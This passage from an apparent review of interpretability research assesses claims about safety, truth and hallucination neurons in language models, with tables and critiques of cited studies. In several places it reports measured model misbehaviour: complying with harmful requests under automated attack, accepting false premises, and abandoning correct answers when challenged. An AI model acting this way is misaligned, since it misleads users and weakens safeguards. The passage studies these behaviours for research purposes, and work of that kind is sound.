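Even with one definition of a safety neuron, the neurons found can depend on the prompts used. Li and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' method to ten datasets of 200 harmful requests each. The overlap, which is the number of neurons found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one, was 0.48 to 0.62 in four models. It fell to 0.14 to 0.19 after they removed neurons that were also important for ordinary requests. They concluded that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region.

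Overlap among ten sets is a strict measure. If ten sets of 100 neurons shared 90 neurons and each had ten unique ones, any two sets would have an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82, but all ten together would have an overlap of only 90/190, or 0.47. Ten random sets would have an overlap near zero, so even 0.14 is well above chance.

The drop from the higher figures to the lower ones is more damaging. Removing the same ordinary-request neurons from all ten sets could lower the overlap this much only if they made up at least four-fifths of the neurons the datasets shared. Most of the shared neurons were therefore not specific to safety. The overlap also depended on the source of the prompts. Nine of the datasets came from one collection, and in Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine to the comparison lowered the safety-only overlap by 3.3%. Adding the tenth dataset, which came from a different source,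 lowered it by 23.7%.

Chu and colleagues report much better stability for their own definition, with overlaps of 0.72 to 0.91 between sets. But they compared random selections of 80% of the same 51 prompt pairs, so any two selections shared most of their prompts. Neither study tested the neurons that Chen and colleagues found.

### Masking neurons in vision-language models

Shi and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence for control, in models that take both images and text. They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation by the length of its output vector. In each layer, they selected the top 3% of neurons on harmful prompts and excluded any that were also in the top 3% on benign prompts.

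They then switched these neurons off in Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the effect with that of switching off random neurons from the same layers. The safety figures are the share of harmful requests across ten languages that received an unsafe answer.

| Neurons switched off | Unsafe answers, harm mainly in image | Unsafe answers, harm mainly in text | Multilingual maths score | General image-and-text score |
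|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

The random neurons were a weak comparison, because Shi and colleagues chose the safety neurons for their large contributions, and a typical random neuron contributes less. The last two columns are better evidence. Removing large contributions at random points in the computation should also have hurt the model's other abilities, but both scores stayed close to the original. These neurons seem to affect safety fairly selectively, at least in this model.

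Training only the safety neurons reduced unsafe answers to 6.2% for image-based harm and 5.5% for text-based harm. Training an equal share of random neurons reduced them to 7.7% and 7.3%, which is 94% and 87% of the same improvement. Random neurons can therefore replace the safety neurons with a small loss, although Shi and colleagues call the safety neurons "irreplaceable" targets. The result closely resembles the one for edited facts, where training random neurons could also teach the model the new answer.

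The sets also varied with language. Those for French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55% to 60%, while the Chinese set overlapped with those for the Indo-European languages by about 30% to 40%. Within one language, the sets for image-based and text-based harm overlapped by 70% to 80%. Part of this overlap may reflect the data. The benign prompts came from a general test of perception and reasoning, so a neuron could qualify by responding to the style or subject of the harmful dataset.

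### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which a single direction in the model's activations mediates refusal. Chu and colleagues compute such a direction from pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful word. They average the residual stream over the model's answer to each prompt, subtract the harmless prompt's average from the harmful prompt's, and average the differences across pairs.

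A direction and a set of neurons can describe the same mechanism. If $d$ is the refusal direction, an MLP layer's contribution along it is

$$y \cdot d = \sum_i h_i\,(v_i \cdot d) + b \cdot d$$

Suppose refusing requires a total contribution of 10. One neuron could supply all of it, or 5,000 neurons could supply 0.002 each. In the second case, some neurons would still rank highest, but none would be a safety neuron in any useful sense. Many small contributions would explain why Chen and colleagues needed so many neurons, why those neurons promote unrelated words, and why the same neurons can also contribute to helpfulness. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody seems to have checked whether those 20,000 neurons write along the refusal direction.

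There is some evidence that the direction controls behaviour. Chu and colleagues report that adding it to the activations of three models under an automated attack raised the average share of safe answers from 62% to 83%.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a larger separate region of many directions. They took the directions in which safety training had changed a model's weights most, then trained the model further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new change along those directions improved maths more than keeping a random part of equal size, but it also increased harmfulness more. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed those directions from the change, maths ability and harmfulness fell together.

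They found no separation in the activations either. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for maths prompts. These results, from five Llama and Qwen models, are strong evidence against a large region devoted to safety. They are weaker evidence against a single refusal direction, because the comparisons use the directions with the most variation, and one important direction among thousands may account for very little of that variation.

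### Can an MLP neuron detect harm?

Chu and colleagues argue that safety neurons amplify a signal of harm but cannot detect the harm themselves. An MLP neuron works on one position in the text at a time, so it cannot compare words. In their account, certain attention heads detect the harmful word, the safety neurons strengthen their signal, and other attention heads turn it into a refusal.

The premise is correct but does not establish the whole conclusion. An MLP neuron cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the text, but one at the position of "bomb" can respond to that word without help from attention. In later layers, attention has already brought in information from other positions, and a neuron could combine several pieces of it to compute that a request is harmful, even if no earlier component had done so.

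Their experiments partly support the account. Zeroing up to 3% of the neurons, starting with the top-ranked ones, sharply weakened the refusal heads' contribution in six models, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. In another test, they took the output of the detection heads from a harmless prompt and inserted it while the model processed the matching harmful one. This removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts in five models, but only 0.7% in Llama 3. Much of the harm signal evidently reaches the refusal heads by other routes, and some of it could originate in MLP neurons.

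Multiplying the output vectors of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5 raised the share of safe answers under attack in all six models, for example from 27% to 88% in Qwen2.5 and from 55% to 70% in Llama 2. Chu and colleagues compared these results with the unaltered models, but not with models in which random neurons were amplified equally. They also made permanent edits that strengthened the attention heads and, in some models, the neurons. In five of the six models, these edits raised the refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-sounding requests by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points. The edited components therefore seem to control how readily a model refuses more than how well it recognises harm.

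## Truth neurons, 2025

Truth is easier to score than safety when a benchmark supplies one true and one false answer to each question, because no one has to judge an open-ended answer. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used such a benchmark and reported that each of six language models contains a small set of 35 to 655 neurons that encode truthfulness regardless of subject. Setting these neurons to zero made the models less accurate on three benchmarks. Most of the drops were large, but the experiments can't distinguish a loss of truthfulness from a loss of the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

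### Scoring neurons on pairs of answers

Li and colleagues found the neurons using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Li and colleagues used a newer version with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. They showed the model both answers in random order, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter.

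For each neuron, they computed two integrated-gradients scores, one for the probability of the right letter ($P_t$) and one for the probability of the wrong letter ($P_f$), and took the difference:

$$D(i) = \text{Attr}_t(i) - \text{Attr}_f(i)$$

By the same algebra as for knowledge neurons, $D(i)$ is how much the gap $P_t - P_f$ would shrink if neuron $i$ alone moved from its actual activation to a baseline value. Suppose this change lowers $P_t$ from 0.70 to 0.62 and raises $P_f$ from 0.28 to 0.35. The two scores are then 0.08 and −0.07, and $D$ is 0.15. A neuron that raises the probability of both letters equally gets a $D$ of zero. This improves on the 2021 score because it excludes neurons that merely help the model reply with some letter.

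Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they kept the neurons whose $D$ exceeded a set percentage of the largest $D$, and then dropped any neuron that passed on fewer than 40% of the questions. They used one half of the data for this selection and the other half to test whether each neuron's average $D$ was above zero. The search covered attention components as well as MLP layers, so "neuron" has a wider meaning here than in most transformer studies.

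The researchers set the percentage by hand for each model. They started at 20% and adjusted it until suppressing the neurons noticeably changed performance without spoiling the model's ability to follow instructions. The final values ranged from 1% to 25%. Because the search required a drop in performance before it could end, finding a drop in all six models is less impressive.

### What suppression did

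The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 50% on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that Li and colleagues converted to two-option questions. It would score 25% on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, unaltered | TruthfulQA, random neurons off | TruthfulQA, truth neurons off | TriviaQA, before / after | MMLU, before / after |
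|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 63.5 / 62.9 | 62.1 / 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 58.6 / 55.2 | 51.9 / 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 60.1 / 59.5 | 50.8 / 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 70.2 / 62.4 | 61.3 / 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 63.4 / 52.1 | 45.2 / 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 59.1 / 49.9 | 58.7 / 55.7 |

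Suppressing an equal number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than a point in every model, so the truth neurons matter more than typical ones. But Li and colleagues had picked the truth neurons for their effect on the answer, and they drew the random neurons uniformly, without matching them to the truth neurons by layer or activity. They did not report a random-neuron control for TriviaQA or MMLU.

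"Truth Neurons" concluded that suppressing truth neurons "leads the models toward producing untruthful responses". But four of the six models ended up within a point of 50%, which is what guessing produces, while a model that preferred false answers would score well below that. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell clearly below 50%, to 43.3%, and its result best supports the paper's interpretation.

OLMo-2-7B is the worst case. It scored barely above chance on TruthfulQA before suppression. Suppression lowered that score by only 1.4 points, or about 11 questions, but lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 23 points, to near chance. If the 655 neurons encoded truth, one would not expect suppressing them to affect TruthfulQA, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to find them, far less than MMLU.

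Low starting accuracy also undermines the step that keeps only correctly answered questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. Half its guesses are right, so it has as many lucky answers as wrong ones, and at an accuracy of $a$ the lucky share of its correct answers is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This comes to 52% for Qwen2.5-3B, 80% for Llama-3.2-3B and 97% for OLMo-2-7B. The true shares are probably lower, because models get some of these questions wrong by believing the misconception. Even so, lucky answers can distort the results, because a model that prefers A when unsure is correct whenever the answer is A. Randomly ordering the options should cancel out the effect of a neuron that always favours A, but keeping only the correct answers removes many of the questions where the answer was B. Some of the neurons found in OLMo-2-7B may therefore reflect a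 preference for a letter.

### Truthfulness or the ability to choose

Li and colleagues gave two reasons to think the neurons encode truth regardless of subject. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer about evenly across TruthfulQA's categories, and it also lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks, except for Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU. Both findings rule out the explanation that the neurons store particular facts. However, all three benchmarks ask for a letter, so suppressing neurons that the model needs to compare two options, or to match the better option to its letter, would produce the same results.

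Several controls could separate the explanations, and *Truth Neurons* reports none of them. One is to keep the format but give the model a task that doesn't involve truth, such as choosing the longer of two sentences. If suppressing the neurons lowers accuracy there too, they help the model handle the format. Another is to have the model answer the original questions in its own words instead of with a letter. A third is to measure perplexity on ordinary text, which would reveal general damage. A fourth is to suppress neurons that the same method finds for an unrelated task, as Wang and colleagues did with skill neurons.

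Zining Zhu, a senior author on *Truth Neurons*, also co-wrote the 2024 critique of knowledge neurons, which applied the procedure for finding facts to English grammar and found similar neurons. An equivalent test here would apply the truth procedure to tasks that have little to do with truthfulness. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* comes close, using an adapted version of Li and colleagues' score as a baseline on four multiple-choice tasks: labelling names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. In Llama 2 7B, silencing the top 100 neurons for each task cut accuracy by 9.5% to 63.9% of its original level. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell by 15.2% and 6.1% on two tasks and rose on the other two.

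The score evidently finds influential neurons for tasks other than truthfulness, though not reliably. Disrupting 100 of the neurons that the study's own method had identified as common to several tasks lowered accuracy by an average of 38.5% in Llama 2 7B and 53.0% in Baichuan 2 7B, again relative to the original level. The tasks share little except their format and the need to understand English, so these neurons may well support general ability, which a truth experiment must rule out as an explanation. The top neurons for these tasks were also concentrated in the middle and upper layers. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern for truth neurons and said it agreed with earlier work on truth, but it does not appear to be specific to truth.

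This was not a replication, because it did not measure truthfulness and used different models. No direct replication of *Truth Neurons* appears to have been published, so its claim is untested.

### Answers that look true

A further problem with TruthfulQA as a source of labels is that test-takers could often guess the true answer in its original multiple-choice version without reading the question. Each question had one true answer and several false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. When the question is whether water can be turned into wine, three options begin with "Yes" and one with "No", so a test-taker can pick the odd one out. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree using such tricks could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The version they built scored about two-thirds.

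The two-answer version that Li and colleagues used was a response to this criticism. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), the benchmark's creators chose false answers similar in length and format to the true ones where possible. They reported that nearly all models did better on the new version, which suggests that the models had not been relying much on shortcuts the old version allowed.

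The new version still has cues to which answers are true. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the true answer without seeing the question, and it scored 83%. The model may have used its knowledge of the world, since many false answers are false whatever the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. A linear classifier with these features labelled single answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

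That classifier was more accurate than any of the six models were on TruthfulQA before suppression, although the tasks differ and the classifier, unlike the models, had trained on other answers from the benchmark. A neuron that favours whichever option starts with "No" would get a positive average $D$ and could be mistaken for a truth neuron. Li and colleagues took both probabilities from the same prompt, but this does not prevent the problem because the cue is a difference between the two answers within that prompt. The drops on TriviaQA suggest that negation is not the whole explanation, since trivia answers are mostly names and other short phrases.

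Namjoo and colleagues also provide data for a better test. They removed the pairs that contributed most to the surface cues, leaving 476 pairs on which the six features had an AUROC of 0.528. They also built 131 questions whose false answers have the features typical of true ones. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark scored 26.7% on those questions, well below chance, so it had learned the cues. Suppressing neurons that track truth should lower a model's accuracy on the 131 questions, while suppressing neurons that track negation should raise it.

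### How far truth directions transfer

Researchers have looked for truth in directions more often than in single neurons. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that separate true statements from false ones and transfer between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain these results. Classifiers that saw only the words were close to chance on most of the datasets, and the published probes transferred substantially better, so these labels are much less confounded with wording than TruthfulQA's. Transfer could still fail badly. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B.

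A probe with accuracy near zero has learned something closely related to truth but applies it backwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this with negation. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes had near-perfect AUROCs on new statements of the first kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROCs on the negated ones were near 0. These probes had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well.

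Even in later layers, transfer failed when the claims required counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The model therefore represented the truth of the harder claims to some extent, but along a different direction.

The closest parallel to a set of truth neurons comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven sets of questions ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. When trained with an L1 penalty, which selects a subset of units, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their selected units. The penalty can exaggerate such differences by dropping redundant units, but probes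 trained without it also pointed in different directions for most pairs and transferred poorly, except between similar tasks such as two sets of general-knowledge questions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or facts within fiction, transferred well to the other four. The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to act dishonestly. A probe trained on all the kinds of data worked on each of them, so a general direction exists. But it was trained on every kind of lie in the test, so it may not work on a new kind.

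Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions control the model's answers, by adding them to the activations of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer, by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be readable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it to produce answers. Li and colleagues claim that truth neurons both represent truth in general and control whether the model answers truthfully. If Ying and colleagues are right, the general direction would do only the first.

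## Hallucination neurons, 2025

A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no basis in what the model has learned or read. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons can predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and that these neurons make the model comply too readily with its user. Five studies tested or extended the claim in 2026. Their results mostly support detecting hallucinations from a few neurons, but give little reason to think that those neurons are special or that changing them corrects false answers.

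### From ten answers to a few dozen neurons

Gao and colleagues used TriviaQA in its original form, in which the model answers questions in its own words. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Requiring all ten answers to be right or all ten to be wrong removes most lucky guesses, which had been a problem for *Truth Neurons*. They also left out questions where the model said it didn't know. They then had GPT-4o mark the words that stated the answer, such as "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is Dublin".

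For each neuron they computed a score called CETT, which is the length of the neuron's contribution $h_i v_i$ relative to the length of its layer's whole output $y$:

$$\text{CETT}_i = \frac{|h_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

If a neuron has an activation of −2 and an output vector of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 10, its score is 1/10, or 0.1. The score ignores the sign of the activation, so two neurons that change the output by equal amounts in opposite directions get the same score.

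Each reply supplied two training examples, one with the scores averaged over the answer words and one with them averaged over all the other words. Only the answer words of wrong replies counted as positive examples, so a neuron that contributes strongly throughout a wrong reply, or whenever the model states any answer, is of little use to the classifier. Gao and colleagues trained the classifier with an L1 penalty and gave the name H-Neurons to the neurons that kept a positive weight.

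The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons remain. The chosen strength gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance favours sets whose suppression does little harm to the model's answers. The resulting sets made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all MLP neurons, with about 160 neurons in Mistral 7B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

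### Detection against random neurons

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of random neurons. They trained every classifier on TriviaQA and tested it on new TriviaQA questions, web search questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about made-up things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the random neurons first and the H-Neurons second.

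| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
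| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

On real questions, the H-Neurons did better in all 18 comparisons, by 7 to 20 points. Guessing would give 50%, since these sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The classifier also transferred to biomedical questions, which is good evidence that it learned something broader than a list of difficult trivia topics.

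The results for invented things vary more. In Llama 3.1 8B the H-Neurons scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and chance, although Gao and colleagues wrote that H-Neurons did better "across all models and evaluation settings". The high scores in other models are also hard to interpret. Any confident answer about a made-up medicine is a hallucination, so the faithful replies must be those where the model declined to answer or questioned the premise. A classifier could score well by telling refusals from answers, which would explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B.

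Later studies repeated the basic result in other models. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 classifiers on a similar contribution score in five models with three to eight billion parameters, including Qwen and Phi models. The classifiers' AUROCs on TriviaQA ranged from 0.805 to 0.902.

Cavus and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open in Gemma 3 4B, using four to nine neurons. They concluded that they had exceeded the original results on the first two datasets because their "gaps" of 0.311 and 0.474 were larger than the original 0.149 and 0.150. But the two gaps are different quantities, since theirs is the AUROC minus 0.5 and the original is the accuracy of the H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. They also describe the original figures as coming from a different model family, but those figures match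 the Gemma 3 4B row of the table above.

A fairer comparison uses the balanced accuracy of the classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the two classes are the same size.

| Gemma 3 4B, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 76.9% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Cavus and colleagues | 71.2% | 78.1% | 65.3% |

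By this measure the replication did worse on two datasets and better on one. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two studies labelled answers differently. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect answers, so a question that the model declined all ten times would count as a hallucination. Some of their classifiers' success may therefore come from recognising refusals. Their results still support the claim that a handful of neurons can detect wrong answers to factual questions, but don't show that detection works better than Gao and colleagues reported.

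### Amplifying the neurons

Gao and colleagues proposed that hallucination is one form of "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they suppressed and amplified the H-Neurons and measured how often the models accepted a question's false premise, followed false information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose as they amplified the neurons, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose at first and then fell.

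None of these benchmarks measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the results are about compliance and only indirectly about hallucination. In one benchmark, compliance isn't clearly a fault, because the prompt instructs the model to answer from fabricated information and the benchmark scores answers that do so as correct.

Gao and colleagues also report no random-neuron control for the scaling experiments, though they used random neurons to test detection. A disrupted model may change a right answer to a wrong one because it has become less capable, and the measure would count that as giving in to the user. The similar trend across four different tests makes general damage a less likely explanation for all of them, but amplifying random neurons with similar contribution scores by the same amount would have tested it directly. Gao and colleagues concluded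 that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

### How many other neurons would do

The original comparison with random neurons doesn't show whether the H-Neurons are the only ones that carry the signal. A random set of nine neurons from a model with 458,752 is unlikely to contain a very informative one, even if thousands exist. Measuring how widely the signal is spread requires larger random sets.

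Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared selected neurons with random ones on questions from medical exams and about biomedical research. They took activations from a single layer just after the model had read the prompt, and selected the neurons that individually best separated hallucinations from correct answers. The selected neurons did better than random ones in sets of fewer than about 50, but the difference had almost disappeared by about 300 neurons.

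The table gives the AUROC of the selected neurons, of 500 random neurons from the same layer, and of the whole layer. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts of questions and hallucinations, gives the AUROC of a hypothetical classifier whose only input is which of the four datasets a question came from.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
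| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The random neurons nearly match the selected ones in every model, which suggests that the hallucination signal is widespread. But the last column weakens this evidence in two of the models. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled datasets with very different hallucination rates. BioMistral, for instance, hallucinated on 61% of the questions in one dataset and 4.5% of those in another. Recognising the dataset is therefore enough for a high score, and a few hundred random neurons can probably do that easily. Dataset recognition could account for most of the result in PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the random neurons scored far above the 0.67 that dataset recognition alone would give. Llama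 3.1 8B therefore provides the best evidence of a widespread hallucination signal.

Vankadaru and colleagues also trained an L1 classifier on all the neurons in the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 3,046 neurons from one layer, while Gao and colleagues had kept about nine from the whole model. The two studies used different data and neuron measurements, but they also set the penalty differently, so the small size of a selected set is weak evidence that few neurons carry the signal.

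*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) used a stronger random-neuron control. The researchers ranked neurons from all layers of three models on one set of facts, then trained new classifiers on the chosen neurons to detect hallucinations in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For each set of 4 to 256 selected neurons, they drew 250 random sets that matched its number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons outperformed the random average at every size, and the advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they outperformed it up to 64 neurons in Mistral, up to 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

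With several thousand neurons on the original set of facts, random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models, for example with an AUROC of 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama. Equally large sets of the lowest-ranked neurons did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52. Many neurons carry the signal, though not all, and selection helps mainly when one wants very few neurons.

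Cavus and colleagues looked for substitutes in another way. They proposed a five-step protocol as a minimum standard for claims that a model represents something in a sparse set of neurons. The table gives the steps and their results in Gemma 3 4B. The results cover all three question sets unless the table names one. A bootstrap resample is a new training set of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with repeats allowed.

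| Step | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate each selected neuron with the unselected ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 19 of 22 do |
| Repeat the selection on five bootstrap resamples | Average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Compare the set with the top neurons under a penalty that spreads weight among correlated neurons | Less than half in common | 0% to 25% in common |
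| Suppress the selected neurons, and random ones from the same layers | No effect beyond that of random neurons | TriviaQA accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons off and 1.4 with random ones off |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Jaccard overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

The first three results are consistent with each other, since an L1 penalty tends to pick somewhat arbitrarily among correlated neurons. The Jaccard overlap for TriviaQA was 0.47, which means that two sets of ten neurons would share six or seven. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same average overlap, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed.

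Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The correlation step is also limited because two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variation, and the hallucination signal could be in the other half. The protocol would be stronger if it also deleted the selected neurons and trained a new classifier on the rest, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment unit. Still, the random sets in the other two studies show that substitutes exist, so the claim of uniqueness fails.

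### Suppression and false answers

Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472. If these neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, which is about five more correct answers in a sample of 500 than with the H-Neurons suppressed. Cavus and colleagues interpreted the drop with the H-Neurons suppressed as confirming the original claim of causal control, because it was statistically significant. But their test compared suppression only with the unaltered model, and did not compare the H-Neurons with the random ones.

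Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490. In MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, both suppression and amplification lowered accuracy on BioASQ, while suppressing random neurons raised it from 0.486 to 0.504. These results are consistent with any disturbance of the chosen neurons doing a little harm, and do not suggest that the neurons produce falsehoods.

Two other studies found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi suppressed H-Neurons in three models and measured hallucinations on 200 new questions in each of six domains. The hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Amplifying the neurons changed the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

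Vankadaru and colleagues tested the neurons with the highest contribution scores and two directions that separated hallucinations from correct answers. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference too small to rule out chance. After correction for multiple tests, targeted changes did no better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Several of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinations, too few to detect an effect. The larger exam datasets had enough, and targeted changes showed no advantage there either.

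The main evidence for control comes from a study of made-up references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B to list papers on computer science topics and checked each part of every reference. They then looked for neurons associated with errors in each part and kept those selected in more than 60% of 20 resamples, which left 30 to 224 neurons per part. The table shows how often each part was correct when they suppressed the neurons found for that part.

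| Part of the reference | Unaltered | Its own neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Suppressing the identified neurons made the titles and authors in references more accurate, as the causal claim predicts, while suppressing random neurons made every part of the references less accurate. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain in author accuracy comes from about six references. The comparison with random neurons gave a p-value of 0.062, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

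Some of the unrelated interventions had effects just as large. Author accuracy also rose to 23.7% when Chen and colleagues amplified the neurons for DOI errors, and to 23.2% when they suppressed those for year errors. A change of six points may be mostly noise. The large drop in title accuracy when they turned off random neurons is also odd, because those were a tiny fraction of the model's 1.77 million neurons. The study justifies repeating the experiment with many more references, but it doesn't yet show that the neurons control citation errors.

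Detecting hallucinations might not make it possible to control them. Vankadaru et al. and Derogar Odolou et al. both predicted hallucinations before the model had written an answer, so at least part of the signal must concern the question or the model's familiarity with its subject. If a neuron's activation reflects that a question is obscure, switching the neuron off won't supply the missing fact.

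Suppression could still help by making the model admit that it doesn't know, as the over-compliance account also predicts. The three null or negative studies were poorly designed to detect this. Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as incorrect, so replacing a false answer with an honest refusal would not have raised accuracy. Most of the other tests made the model choose from a fixed list of answers. These results count against the idea that suppression makes answers correct. A test of whether it makes a model more cautious would have to let the model decline, count only its confident false answers, and compare the H-Neurons with equally active random ones.

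### Same subject, different task

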